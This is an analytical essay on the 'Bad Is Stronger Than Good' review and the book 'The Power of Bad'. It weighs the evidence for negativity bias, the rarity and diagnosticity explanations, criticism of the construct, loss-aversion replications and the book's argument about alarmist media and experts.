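# "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" and The Power of Bad: the claim, its critics and its use against predictions of doom

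## What the 2001 paper claimed and the evidence it gathered

Negativity bias is the tendency for bad things to affect people more than good things of equal size. Psychologists had noticed it for decades in separate areas, such as first impressions and reactions to losing money. In their 2001 review article, *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Catrin Finkenauer and Kathleen Vohs argued that these findings were all part of one general pattern. They reviewed research on marriage, learning, emotion, memory, health, child development and other topics, and concluded that the asymmetry may be among the most basic principles in psychology. Baumeister and the journalist John Tierney later wrote a popular book on the subject, *The Power of Bad* (2019). They call the tendency the negativity effect, offer advice on coping with it and accuse journalists, politicians and experts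 of exploiting it.

"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It compares events of the same type that differ in valence, meaning whether they are good or bad for the person concerned, such as losing money and winning it, receiving criticism and praise, or losing friends and gaining them. The paper claims that when two such events are equal in magnitude, the bad one has the greater psychological effect. Good can still outweigh bad overall, because most lives contain far more good events than bad ones, and many good events together can outweigh a single bad one. This is how the paper reconciles its thesis with surveys in which most people report being happy. It also allows that other psychological regularities could sometimes override this one.

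"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" uses "good" to mean desirable, beneficial or pleasant outcomes, and "bad" to mean the opposite. "Strength" means causal impact. One thing is stronger than another if its effects are "larger, more consistent, more multifaceted, or more lasting". Because of the "or", a bad event that hurts no more than a good one pleases can still count as stronger if the hurt lasts longer or spreads into other parts of life. The definition doesn't settle which event is stronger when these measures conflict, such as when a bad event has a larger effect that fades sooner, which is roughly what happens with memory.

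### How the authors chose and ranked their studies

"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" is a narrative review, in which Baumeister and his co-authors read a large number of studies, described them and judged whether good or bad had the stronger effect. In a meta-analysis, researchers collect every study that fits a set of rules and pool the measured effects into an average. Baumeister and his co-authors saw no way to run a systematic search on words like "good" and "bad", so they emailed the members of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, received about 100 replies, and used those as a starting point for searches in each field. They looked for studies that compared good with bad, preferably with a neutral control group as well. Without a control group, a difference between people who received praise and people who received criticism could come from either the praise or the criticism.

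"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" openly gave more weight to agreement across many fields than to the strength of the evidence in any one of them. That approach suits a claim about breadth, but it can't produce an average size for the effect, and it offers little protection if colleagues tend to remember, and journals tend to print, the striking cases. Its authors, to their credit, looked for reversals and hoped to find some, because a few solid exceptions would have let them build a richer theory of when good is stronger.

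The hardest problem was finding good and bad events of equal size to compare. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed lottery winners and people paralysed in accidents, about a year after the event, along with people who had experienced neither. The winners were no happier than the comparison group, while the accident victims were less happy. This suggests that bad events affect happiness for longer than good ones, but only if winning the lottery is as good as being paralysed is bad. Baumeister and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can establish this. If paralysis is the bigger event, its size alone could explain the difference.

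So they put most trust in studies that matched good and bad events in size, which is easiest to do with money. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) had people imagine gaining or losing the same sum, and participants reported more distress over the loss than pleasure over the gain. Economists and psychologists call the corresponding pattern in choices loss aversion, meaning that people give more weight to losing a sum than to gaining it.

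Where good and bad events had no common unit, "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" favored studies that covered every event of a day or a week, so that no researcher had picked a pair of unequal size. A diary study by Sheldon, Ryan and Reis (1996) found that a bad day lowered people's well-being the next day, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. David and colleagues (1997) found that bad events affected both good and bad moods, while good events affected only good moods. Diaries sample events as they occur, but they don't guarantee that a day's bad events were the same size as its good ones.

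### Marriages and cancer patients

The paper's best-known number, a ratio of five to one, comes from research on marriage. John Gottman and his colleagues filmed couples in the laboratory and at home as they talked about their day, the nutritional value of foods or the things they fought about, and coded each partner's behaviour as positive or negative. The quality of the marriage was more closely related to negative behaviour than to positive behaviour. In 1994 Gottman proposed that a relationship needs at least five good interactions for every bad one, and that couples below this ratio will probably break up. Baumeister and his co-authors concluded from this ratio that bad events in close relationships are, on average, about five times as powerful as good ones.

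That reads too much into the ratio. Five to one is a proposed threshold between couples who last and couples who don't. It would measure the force of a single act only if the acts caused the outcome, but unhappy spouses may snap at each other because their marriage is already failing.

Wills, Weiss and Patterson (1974) tried to apportion the influence more directly by having spouses report daily, for two weeks, on each other's behaviour and on their own satisfaction with the marriage. Of the variation in satisfaction that these reports could explain, displeasing acts accounted for 65% and pleasing acts for 25%, although pleasing acts were about three times as common. Spouses also showed a statistically significant tendency to answer displeasing acts with displeasing acts, which might be how a small slight grows. Their tendency to return pleasing acts was weaker and not statistically significant.

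These are correlations too. Following couples over time helps somewhat, because the conflict then comes before the outcome. Huston and colleagues (2001) tracked couples for more than a decade and found that those who later divorced had shown more negativity and distress early in the marriage than those who stayed happily together, but no less love or affection. Some underlying conflict or personality problem could still have caused both the early distress and the divorce. "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" concedes this but replies that something bad would still be doing the damage. That is a fair reply, but it makes a looser claim than one about the relative force of kind and unkind acts.

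The health evidence is weaker. Schulz and colleagues (1996) followed 238 cancer patients who were receiving radiation treatment, 70 of whom died within eight months. The patients completed the Life Orientation Test, which has separate items for optimism and pessimism, so the researchers could test whether each predicted death. Pessimism did, but only among patients aged 30 to 59, while optimism did not at any age. The study is correlational, and a single significant result confined to one age group is weak support for a general law.

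Much better data now exist. In *Optimism Versus Pessimism as Predictors of Physical Health*, Scheier, Swanson and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 61 samples with a total of 221,133 people, scoring optimism and pessimism separately. Michael Scheier had helped devise the questionnaire and was one of Schulz's co-authors. The absence of pessimism correlated with better physical health at 0.029 and the presence of optimism at 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The difference was statistically significant, so the direction that Baumeister and his colleagues reported has held up. But neither trait predicts much, since even a correlation of 0.029 corresponds to less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in health.

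The problem of equal magnitude affects other parts of the health section. Exam stress weakened medical students' immune responses, and relaxation training did not prevent this. The reviewers inferred that bad events impair the body's defences while good events fail to boost them, but relaxation training is hardly a good event equal in magnitude to first-year medical exams.

### What the experiments add

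Experiments remove most of the doubt about cause, because chance decides who gets the bad event. As evidence for the power of feedback, "Bad Is Stronger Than Good" relied in part on experiments by Leary, Tambor, Terdal and Downs (1995). In one, participants learned that they were in or out of a group. Some believed that the other members had chosen, others that the assignment was random. Deliberate rejection changed people's self-esteem, but deliberate acceptance and random assignment did not. In another experiment, a stranger listened to participants talk about themselves. Participants then heard either nothing or that the stranger did or did not like them, accept them or want to meet them. Rejection pushed self-esteem below its earlier level, while acceptance and hearing nothing left it unchanged.

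Later evidence weighs against this result, including a meta-analysis of 192 studies of social exclusion that Baumeister co-authored, Blackhart, Nelson and colleagues' *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions but Neither Causes Immediate Distress nor Lowers Self-Esteem* (2009). Rejected people had the same self-esteem as neutral controls, while acceptance raised self-esteem moderately, the reverse of the 2001 pattern. The mood results fit the thesis better, because rejection shifted people's feelings in a negative direction, typically to a flat neutral state, while acceptance improved them only slightly.

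Another meta-analysis from the same year, Gerber and Wheeler's *On Being Rejected* (2009), covered 88 studies and reached the opposite conclusion, that rejection lowered self-esteem by 0.70 of a standard deviation. The results may differ partly because of the comparison groups, since a rejected person can score below an accepted one without scoring below someone who received no feedback. Because the two meta-analyses conflict, the experiments by Leary and his colleagues can't settle much on their own.

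Psychologists have long studied reward and punishment in learning, but most of that work is hard to use as a test of the thesis. It used rats, with food pellets as rewards and electric shocks as punishments, and nobody knows how many pellets equal one shock. Older studies of human learners that compared sweets with loud noises have the same weakness.

Costantini and Hoving (1973) avoided this problem by using marbles. Some children started with an empty container and won marbles by doing well. Others started with a full container and lost marbles by doing badly. The same number of marbles depended on the same performance in both conditions, so only the framing as gain or loss differed. The tasks were to walk as slowly as possible along a board, and to wait as long as possible before announcing that two pictures of animals matched. The children who stood to lose marbles held back longer on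 both tasks.

This is one of the cleanest comparisons in the paper, but it is narrow, because both tasks required children to inhibit a response, and a threat of loss might suit that kind of task particularly well. The reviewers also cited studies in which punishment sped up learning on tasks that required an active response, but those punishments, such as a loud tone or the word "Wrong", may not have matched the rewards in size.

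Studies of first impressions can also match good and bad items in strength by having people rate them beforehand. Anderson (1965) used personality traits with known favourability ratings, choosing positive and negative ones equally far from neutral. Participants read lists of these traits and gave their overall impression of the person described. All-bad lists lowered the impression more than all-good lists raised it, whereas simple averaging would have made the two shifts equal. When a list mixed the two, the bad traits lowered the overall rating by more than averaging or adding would predict, while the good traits had no such extra effect. Anderson was trying to defend an averaging model at the time, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the results.

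Bolster and Springbett (1961) studied the same question in job interviews. Interviewers who leaned towards hiring a candidate needed 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information, on average, to switch to rejection, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable pieces to switch to hiring. Part of this asymmetry of a little over two to one may be good sense, as the reviewers themselves noted, because a bad hire can cost an employer more than a missed good one. If so, the interviewers were weighing consequences of different sizes, and the study doesn't meet the condition of equal magnitude, even though it counts single pieces of information on both sides.

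The ratios in the paper measure different things. Gottman's five to one counts interactions in marriages, and the interview figure counts facts about a candidate. The marble experiment supports the claim that bad is stronger than good but gives no ratio. The largest ratio, Gottman's, comes from research on marriage, where cause and effect are hardest to separate.

### The exceptions the authors conceded

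The evidence on memory was the most mixed. Some studies fit the thesis well. Pratto and John (1991) showed people trait words and asked them only to name the colour of the ink, and the participants were later twice as likely to remember the bad traits as the good ones. In several experiments, people also recalled bad behaviour by strangers better than good behaviour.

People's memories of their own lives, however, favored the good in two studies. Skowronski and colleagues (1991) compared people's recall of everyday events in their own lives and in a friend's. People remembered the friend's pleasant and unpleasant events equally well, but they remembered their own pleasant events better than their unpleasant ones, at least among events that were neither very typical nor very unusual. Walker, Vogl and Thompson (1997) had people rate personal experiences as they happened and again after three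 months, a year and four and a half years. People still remembered what had happened, but their feelings about the events faded, and faded faster for the bad ones.

Baumeister and colleagues concluded that three forces compete in memory: the power of bad, a wish to think well of oneself, and a tendency to recall whatever matches one's current mood. They also argued that if the mind works to suppress bad memories, that effort is a sign of how strong bad experiences are. That may be true, but the argument makes the thesis very hard to refute, because both lasting and fading bad memories would then support it. Their own definition of strength includes lasting effects, so on that measure the faster fading of bad feelings is evidence against the thesis, whatever causes it.

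"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" calls optimism about the future the closest thing to a general reversal that its authors found. People tend to expect good things to happen to them and misfortune to happen to others. But the paper does not count this as a reliable exception, because people facing a specific decision still seem more anxious to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. It cites gambling studies such as Atthowe's (1960), in which people chose among wagers. When participants departed from the option with the best expected value, 71% of their choices leaned towards avoiding losses.

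"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" also cites optimism as evidence for its thesis. Hoorens (1995) asked students to compare their own chances of various events with those of an average person of the same age, sex and school. The students underestimated their risk of bad events more than they overestimated their chances of good ones, and the paper took this as a sign that the wish to avoid bad events is the stronger motive. That may well be right about motives, but the thesis fits awkwardly as a description of beliefs, because the students' larger error was underestimating their risk of bad events.

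"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" reports isolated contrary results but no field in which good was consistently stronger. One partial reversal is in judgements of ability, where a brilliant performance can count for more than a poor one. The paper also mentions that people use positive words more often than negative ones, but argues that this is not contrary evidence, because it holds that good things are frequent while bad things are powerful.

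### Rozin and Royzman's parallel review

Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, two psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, had been working on the same idea independently and published their own review in the same year. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (2001) they started from contamination. A cockroach that briefly touches a meal makes it inedible to most people, yet no delicacy exists that could make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. They divided the bias into four forms:

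- Negative potency: a bad event has more psychological force than a good event of the same objective size. This is the form that most resembles the thesis of Baumeister and his co-authors.
- Steeper negative gradients: bad events grow worse, as they come nearer in space or time, faster than good events grow better. The main evidence was an experiment by Brown (1948), who measured how hard rats pulled towards food or away from a shock at different points along an alley.
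- Negativity dominance: a mixture of good and bad seems worse than the sum of its parts.
- Negative differentiation: people have a richer vocabulary and more complex ideas for bad things than for good ones.

Rozin and Royzman considered negativity dominance the most robust of these, and they illustrated it with money. Suppose that losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good. Someone who does both should feel neutral overall. If the combination still feels bad, the loss has dominated. The test already accounts for potency because it starts from how good or bad each part feels on its own, so it needs no objective scale for comparing a cockroach with a dinner. Testing for potency does require such a scale, usually money, and Rozin and Royzman thought this seriously limited what anyone could demonstrate about it.

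They were also more cautious in places, describing the bias as far from universal and noting that Matlin and Stang's book on the "Pollyanna principle" documents biases in the positive direction. They considered adding a fifth form, slower adaptation to bad events than to good ones, but decided against it because they saw little evidence for it. The evidence they considered included the study of lottery winners and accident victims, which Baumeister and colleagues had placed near the start of their own case.

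Two teams reached the same conclusion separately, which is some reason to take it seriously, but they drew partly on the same studies. Both reviews cite Schulz's research on cancer patients, Pratto and John's on ink colours, and Kahneman and Tversky's on losses, so the agreement is mostly between two readings of an overlapping literature.

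## Why bad might be stronger, and whether badness is the cause

### The evolutionary argument

Baumeister and colleagues explain the asymmetry by natural selection. An animal that overlooks some food or a possible mate will usually get another chance, but one that overlooks a predator may not. They argue that animals that responded more strongly to bad things would therefore have left more descendants, and that humans have inherited the tendency.

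They also argue that survival depends on several things all going right, so one failure can be fatal but no one success is enough. A person with a sound heart and lungs still dies if the brain fails, and a group that has found food and water still dies out if it can't keep predators away. They suggest that it is useful for bad feelings to last, so that people don't repeat their mistakes, and for good feelings to fade, so that people keep looking for something better.

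Their closest thing to direct evidence comes from people born unable to feel pain, who can still feel physical pleasure. These people tend to die from mishaps. Children with the condition have bitten off their fingers or tongues, and one person didn't feel a ruptured appendix and so didn't seek treatment in time.

Baumeister and his co-authors call part of this argument "admittedly speculative", namely the claim that people who concentrate on preventing bad things do better than people who concentrate on maximizing good ones. The argument also explains only why people should fear a large harm, such as a fatal attack, more than they want a small benefit, such as a meal. It doesn't explain why losing $50 should hurt more than winning $50 pleases. That would take a further step, perhaps that evolution gave animals a crude rule of reacting strongly to anything bad because some bad things are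 fatal. This is plausible, but the cases of people who can't feel pain don't support it. These people lack an entire warning system, and their injuries show that pain is useful, but pain could be useful without outweighing an equal pleasure.

The weakest-link argument is also limited, because it applies only where every part is necessary. Someone who applies for ten jobs needs only one offer and can succeed despite nine rejections.

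Rozin and Royzman also start from death, but they draw a testable prediction from it. Death matters to natural selection because it ends the chance to reproduce, so loss aversion might change with age, and differences between men and women might appear around menopause. They offer no data, and they note that older people can still help their children and grandchildren, which would make the pattern harder to see.

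### Rarity and diagnosticity

The main rival explanation is that bad things have more effect because they are rarer or more informative. Unkelbach, Alves and Koch (2020) give the fullest version of this view in *Negativity bias, positivity bias, and valence asymmetries*. Most people meet far more good things than bad ones, and unusual things attract attention and are easier to remember. A negativity bias would then be a by-product of living in mostly pleasant surroundings. Baumeister and his co-authors, whose evidence came mostly from Americans and Western Europeans, themselves wondered whether good events might have the greater power among people living through desperate times.

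Information theory measures how surprising an event is, in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the event's probability. Suppose that three out of every four acts you see are good. A good act then carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits of information, and a bad act carries log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits, almost five times as much. These figures depend only on how common each kind of act is, so if three acts in four were bad, they would swap.

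An experiment could test this by varying how common good and bad things are. If rarity causes the asymmetry, making good things rare should make them stronger than bad ones. If badness causes it, bad things should stay stronger however common they become. If both contribute, making good things rare should weaken the asymmetry, or reverse it by less than its original size.

Rarity is only part of what makes information useful. A sneeze may be rare, but it doesn't help you judge whether someone is honest. Diagnosticity is how much a piece of information helps you judge which category a person or thing belongs to. The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston used it to explain why bad acts dominate first impressions. People expect an honest person to be honest nearly all the time but know that liars often tell the truth, so they treat a lie as stronger evidence of someone's character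 than a true statement.

Suppose that dishonest people lie 30% of the time when a lie would help them, and honest people 2%. A lie is then 15 times as likely to come from a dishonest person as from an honest one. A true statement is only 1.4 times as likely to come from an honest person (98% against 70%), so hearing one barely helps you tell them apart.

Good performances reveal more about people's ability than bad ones do. If a brilliant student solves a very hard problem 30% of the time and an ordinary student 2% of the time, you learn a lot about a student from a success but little from a failure, because both usually fail. Skowronski and Carlston found in their experiments that dishonest acts affected people's judgements more than honest ones did, while intelligent acts affected them more than stupid ones did. This is hard to explain if badness alone gives information its weight.

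Baumeister and his co-authors had two answers. One was that diagnosticity applies only to how people form impressions of others, and doesn't obviously explain trauma or why one bout of sickness can put someone off a food. Rozin and Royzman thought the reversal for ability was good evidence that frequency and diagnosticity matter, but they also doubted that either could explain why a cockroach ruins a meal.

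Their other answer was an experiment by Martijn, Spears, van der Pligt and Jakobs (1992), who described people as corrupt or incorruptible and as clever or stupid, in all four combinations, and asked for an overall impression. Every combination with a bad trait, including incorruptible and stupid, produced a worse impression than the average of its two traits, while the combination of two good traits did not. So bad traits weighed more even for ability, where good performances are supposed to be more diagnostic.

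The two results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. In Skowronski and Carlston's 1987 studies, people predicted how someone would behave, while Martijn and colleagues asked what people thought of someone overall. Diagnosticity could explain the predictions while something else affects how much people like someone. That other factor may be badness, or it may be rarity, if people meet fewer bad traits than good ones in daily life.

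### Experiments that separate badness from rarity

Pratto and John (1991) asked participants to name the ink colours of trait words. People took longer when the word described a bad trait, apparently because its meaning distracted them. In a third experiment, Pratto and John tested the rarity explanation directly by varying the proportions of good and bad words. People were still slower on the bad words, whichever kind was more common.

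Abele (1985) varied whether events were expected. People thought more about unexpected events than expected ones. They also thought more about bad events than good ones, by about the same margin whether or not they had expected the event. In *Negative information weighs more heavily on the brain* (1998), Ito, Larsen and colleagues recorded electrical activity in the brain while people looked at pictures. Unpleasant pictures produced a larger response than pleasant ones, although both were equally probable, extreme and arousing.

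The strongest evidence on the other side comes from evaluative conditioning, which means learning to like or dislike something from what it is paired with. If someone repeatedly sees a triangle next to a kitten, they tend to start liking the triangle. If bad is generally stronger, pairing the triangle with something nasty should have a larger effect than pairing it with something nice. Sperlich's 2024 doctoral thesis, *A Dual-Force Perspective on Evaluative Conditioning*, includes work on this with Christian Unkelbach, published as a journal article in 2025. They selected the studies in a 2010 meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues that also had a neutral pairing, 56 for good pairings and 59 for bad ones. Good pairings shifted people's liking by 0.33 of a standard deviation and bad pairings by 0.40. The difference is in the direction Baumeister would expect, but it was not statistically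 significant, and even at face value the effect of bad pairings was only about 1.2 times as large.

Sperlich and Unkelbach suspected that the bias was missing because these experiments nearly always use equal numbers of good and bad pairings. So they ran four experiments in which one kind was rare. In the third, 192 people saw five coloured shapes. Some saw each shape next to a pleasant or unpleasant picture, and others saw it next to a win or a loss in a wheel-of-fortune game. Within each version, some participants saw four shapes with good pairings and one with a bad pairing, and the others saw the reverse. Participants then rated how much they liked the shapes. These are the average ratings for the pictures and the game together:

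| | Shapes with good pairings | Shapes with bad pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Bad pairings rare | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Good pairings rare | 0.97 | −0.16 |

In all four experiments, good and bad pairings both had more effect when they were rare. The first two experiments used only the game, and the fourth used only pictures. *Negativity Bias* (Sperlich and Zorn, 2026), a summary for general readers, concluded that rare things have more effect whether they are good or bad.

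That description is fair, but the comparison is between groups of participants. Among participants who rarely saw bad pairings, the shape with the bad pairing ended up no further from zero than the shapes with good ones. The experiments included no neutral shapes, so nobody can tell which kind of pairing affected those participants more. The results therefore show that rarity strengthens the effect of both good and bad things, but not that it produces the negativity bias found elsewhere.

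The effect is also fragile. Two further experiments, which used fewer pairings and showed each participant both arrangements, found no significant effect. The two researchers concede that detecting it takes large samples.

Sperlich and Unkelbach reply to Pratto and John that people have a lifetime of experience in which trait words like "sadistic" apply to few people, and a few minutes in a laboratory with equal numbers of good and bad words won't erase it. People have no such history with stock photographs, they argue, and so show no built-in bias towards the bad ones. The argument is reasonable, but the brain recordings are hard to reconcile with it, because those participants were looking at pictures too. One could answer that the scenes in unpleasant pictures are themselves rare in most people's lives. But nearly everything bad is rare in the lives of people who volunteer for experiments,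 so the rarity explanation would then be difficult to test in a laboratory at all.

An asymmetry can also come from the way people sample their options. *Why do valence asymmetries emerge in value learning?* describes a computer model that learns by trial and error and gives no special role to gains or losses. It starts by treating every option as neutral and mostly picks whichever currently looks best. The model still reproduces the asymmetry seen in human learners, and it distinguishes less accurately among losing options than among winning ones.

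Neither side thinks its explanation excludes the other. Sperlich and Unkelbach wrote that dismissing evolution would be unwise, given how strongly people react to disgusting things, and Rozin and Royzman expected several causes to operate at once. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) tries to combine the evolutionary and ecological accounts in a single formal model, and describes the theory as still contested. The evidence so far suggests that rarity and diagnosticity account for part of the asymmetry, at least in judgements of people, and that some of it remains when experimenters hold both constant. Nobody has measured how much remains across the range of topics in the 2001 review.

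### Corns's objection and Baumeister's replies

Jennifer Corns, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, thinks the whole debate starts from a badly formed claim. In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* (2018), she argued that "strength" has no fixed meaning in the 2001 paper. She listed more than a dozen measures that the paper treats as signs of strength, including how long people take to process something, how well they remember it, how well it predicts distress and whether it causes a response in the brain. Something can be strong by one measure and weak by another. A person's fear of spiders, for example, might predict their distress very well but the length of their marriage very badly.

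In Corns's most damaging example, Baumeister and his co-authors count it as a sign of bad information's power when people spend longer on it, and also when people reach a decision faster because of it. An example of the faster decisions is a study by Yzerbyt and Leyens (1991), in which a little evidence that an actor was unlikable was enough to rule the actor out of a likable role. Corns concludes that no result can count against the claim if opposite results both support it.

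"Bad Is Stronger Than Good" (2001) contains an even clearer case. Krull and Dill (1998) found that people inferred character traits more readily from happy behaviour than from sad behaviour, which looks like evidence that good is stronger. But people were slower to draw conclusions about the sad behaviour, and the paper treats this as consistent with its theme that people process bad things more deeply.

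Corns also thinks that many experiences are too mixed to classify as good or bad. Detailed criticism from a colleague, for example, is unpleasant to read but beneficial. She offers other explanations for particular findings. In a marriage, for instance, people expect hugs but not insults, so an insult may do more damage because it is a surprise.

Corns goes too far in saying that no evidence could confirm or refute the claim. The marble experiment could have gone the other way, with the children who stood to win marbles holding back longer. Slow processing and quick decisions are also compatible if people study each bad fact closely and then need fewer of them. But the reviewers needed to specify in advance which measure counted in which setting, and they didn't. Corns's objection therefore weakens the step from individual experiments to a general law, but not the experiments themselves.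 She accepts that narrower claims could be tested, such as that people remember events they judge bad better than events they judge good.

In *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, Farsides (2020) interviewed Baumeister and raised some of these points. Baumeister replied that people automatically classify most things as good or bad in under half a second, whatever philosophers think of the definitions. On the question of equal magnitude, he cited studies that match good and bad exactly, using money or marbles. He also cited a study in which teachers could earn the same bonus for the same improvement in their pupils' results. Some received the money up front and had to repay it if the pupils fell short, while others were paid only afterwards.

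This is a good answer for those studies, but it doesn't help with marriages, trauma or health, where there is no common unit. The 2001 paper rests its case on breadth, and much of that breadth comes from these areas.

Farsides also asked whether Baumeister trusted the research, given how many findings in social psychology have failed to replicate. Baumeister thought the replication problem was overstated. Even if many published results were flukes, he argued, chance should have produced as many showing that good is stronger as showing that bad is, and it hasn't.

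That would be right if every result had the same chance of reaching the reviewers. Imagine 1,000 studies of topics in which good and bad are equally strong. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 25 will show by chance that bad is stronger and about 25 that good is. If all of the first group get published but only one in five of the second, a reader will find 25 studies showing that bad is stronger and five showing that good is. Baumeister and his co-authors may have added to the imbalance by starting from examples that colleagues sent in.

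Selection can create a false asymmetry even more easily when the evidence is a significant effect for bad and a non-significant one for good, a pattern that the 2001 review often cites. Suppose good and bad have equally large effects, and a study has a 50% chance of detecting each. If the two tests are independent, a quarter of such studies will detect only the bad effect and another quarter only the good one. Anyone who collected only the first quarter would have a large literature that seemed to show that bad is stronger.

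Baumeister's partial defence is that many of the researchers weren't looking for an asymmetry, and some would have preferred not to find one. He says this was true of his own work on rejection and acceptance, where symmetrical results would have been more convenient. Those researchers are therefore unlikely to have fished for the result, but editors and reviewers could still have favoured studies that found it. A better check is to use studies collected for a different purpose, such as those in Hofmann's meta-analysis, where the asymmetry was small and could have been due to chance.

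### Lottery winners and loss aversion since 2001

The 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims had only 22 winners, far too few to rule out a moderate and lasting gain in happiness. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and compared winners of large prizes with matched players. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted more than a decade with no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were significantly smaller, so the old finding may be partly right about mood. But the 1978 study is no longer evidence that the benefits of good fortune wear off within a year or so.

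The evidence for loss aversion has held up better. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. A value of 2 means that a loss weighs as much as a gain twice its size, so someone would want the chance to win $200 before risking $100 on a coin toss. Few features of study design were strongly related to the size of the estimate.

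Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) pooled a much narrower set of studies and found a lower average, 1.31. Only six of their 19 studies showed significant loss aversion. These results may depend partly on the sums that experimenters choose. Many experiments offer a wider range of gains than losses, so a $20 loss is one of the worst outcomes on offer, while a $20 gain is a middling one. Walasek and Stewart (2015) varied the ranges and found that loss aversion disappeared when they were equal and reversed when losses had the wider range. As in the conditioning experiments, the weight people gave a loss depended partly on what else they had seen.

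Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave Kahneman and Tversky's choice problems from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results replicated, with somewhat smaller effects. This is only indirect evidence about loss aversion, because most of the problems concern people's preference for certainty and their willingness to gamble when facing losses, rather than how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain.

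The size of the stakes also seems to matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists a mixed result from Dana Zeif and Eldad Yechiam (2022). They reproduced an earlier finding of loss aversion using its original design. But when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts. In *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, Zeif and Yechiam (2025) tested reports that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain, and found evidence of no difference.

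These null results matter for Baumeister's reply about money. A gain and a loss of the same sum are closest to equal in value when the sum is small. Losing half your savings does more harm than gaining the same amount does good, but losing $5 does almost exactly as much harm as winning $5 does good. Small sums are therefore the cleanest test of whether bad is stronger at equal magnitude, and the evidence for loss aversion is weakest for small sums.

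## How The Power of Bad turns the finding into a charge against media and experts

*The Power of Bad* takes the negativity bias as established and asks who profits from it. In the book's opening pages, which LibraryAware reproduces, Tierney and Baumeister blame "merchants of bad", people who have gained money or power "by frightening the public and fomenting hatred". In a 2020 interview with City Journal, Tierney named politicians, journalists and activists as examples, and also complained about experts who dwell on worst cases. The argument runs as follows:

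1. People pay more attention to bad news than to good news.
2. Anyone who supplies bad news therefore gains an audience, votes or funding.
3. This rewards suppliers for exaggerating threats, and they do.
4. The public becomes more afraid than the facts justify, and supports remedies that do more harm than the threat.

Tierney and Baumeister call the result the Crisis Crisis, a never-ending series of exaggerated threats that lead to bad decisions. For example, they compare terrorism with bathtubs, which kill more Americans in most years. The comparison shows that people's fears don't match the death toll. To judge whether governments overreacted, though, you would need to know how many people terrorists would have killed if governments had done less.

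Opioid painkillers fit the argument better, because the book says the response to the alarm also did harm. In its account, as described in *There are more negatively-loaded words than positive ones* (Lezard, 2020), a scare over misuse led lawmakers to restrict prescriptions, which left thousands of patients in more pain and increased the use of illegal or more dangerous drugs. According to the book's figures, cited in a review republished by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), opioids have relieved chronic pain for tens of millions of people, and about 1 to 2% become addicted. But 1% of tens of millions is hundreds of thousands of people, so the low rate doesn't show that the alarm was excessive.

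The book also describes a "Golden Age fallacy", which Tierney described to Farsides as the ancient delusion that life used to be better and will keep getting worse. Tierney and Baumeister counter it with the example of nineteenth-century Britain, then the world's most prosperous country, where the average citizen worked more than sixty hours a week, without an annual holiday, from the age of ten until he died in his fifties. They think people have become gloomier as they have become healthier and richer. *Why We Seek Out Negativity* (Cooperman, 2020) repeats a figure they cite from a national survey of American preteens, in which one in three feared that the Earth would no longer exist when they grew up.

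### The Rule of Four and the book's advice

The Rule of Four is the book's rule of thumb that it takes about four good things to overcome one bad thing. In *Cheer up, negativity takes the shine off your life*, Tierney and Baumeister (2020) trace it to studies of moods and interactions and of the impact of customers' product ratings. In The Jordan Harbinger Show's *Worksheet for John Tierney* (2020), Tierney says that many such studies found that a bad event has at least three times the impact of a comparable good one. Three good events would then only break even, so he recommends at least four. Baumeister told The Southern Star that bad things are at least twice as powerful as good ones in general, and usually at least three times as powerful in emotions and relationships.

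Both authors call the rule a rough gauge and say it isn't a universal law of nature. Cooperman notes that they present it as an average, which fails for something as serious as adultery. Baumeister told Farsides that most people think no number of good deeds can make up for a murder.

With those caveats, the rule is a sensible reminder, but the evidence for the number four is weak. Loss aversion averages about two to one, and Gottman's five to one is a threshold for marriages. The rule also ignores the size of good and bad events, so making someone four cups of tea would be enough to make up for forgetting their birthday.

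Tierney and Baumeister's main advice for private life is the "Negative Golden Rule", that what you don't do to others matters most. They tell readers to avoid mistakes before trying to excel, to promise no more than they can deliver, and not to expect gratitude for doing extra. They advise managers to give criticism early in a conversation and praise afterwards, because criticism makes employees forget the praise that came before it. They also recommend penalties over rewards for teaching and motivating people. The AIER reviewer, who otherwise praised the book highly, found this hard to reconcile with their approval of a Frito-Lay manager who replaced unpaid suspensions with paid days off for reflection and got better work as a result.

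For public alarms, Tierney gave City Journal three assumptions to keep in mind whatever crisis someone is promoting:

- The world will always seem to be in crisis.
- The crisis is never as bad as it sounds.
- The solution could easily make things worse.

He also recommends a "Low-Bad Diet", which The Jordan Harbinger Show describes as four positive news stories for every negative one. This fits oddly with Baumeister's statement to Farsides that he favours realism and detests simplistic advice about positive thinking, because a fixed ratio of good news to bad takes no account of what is happening in the world.

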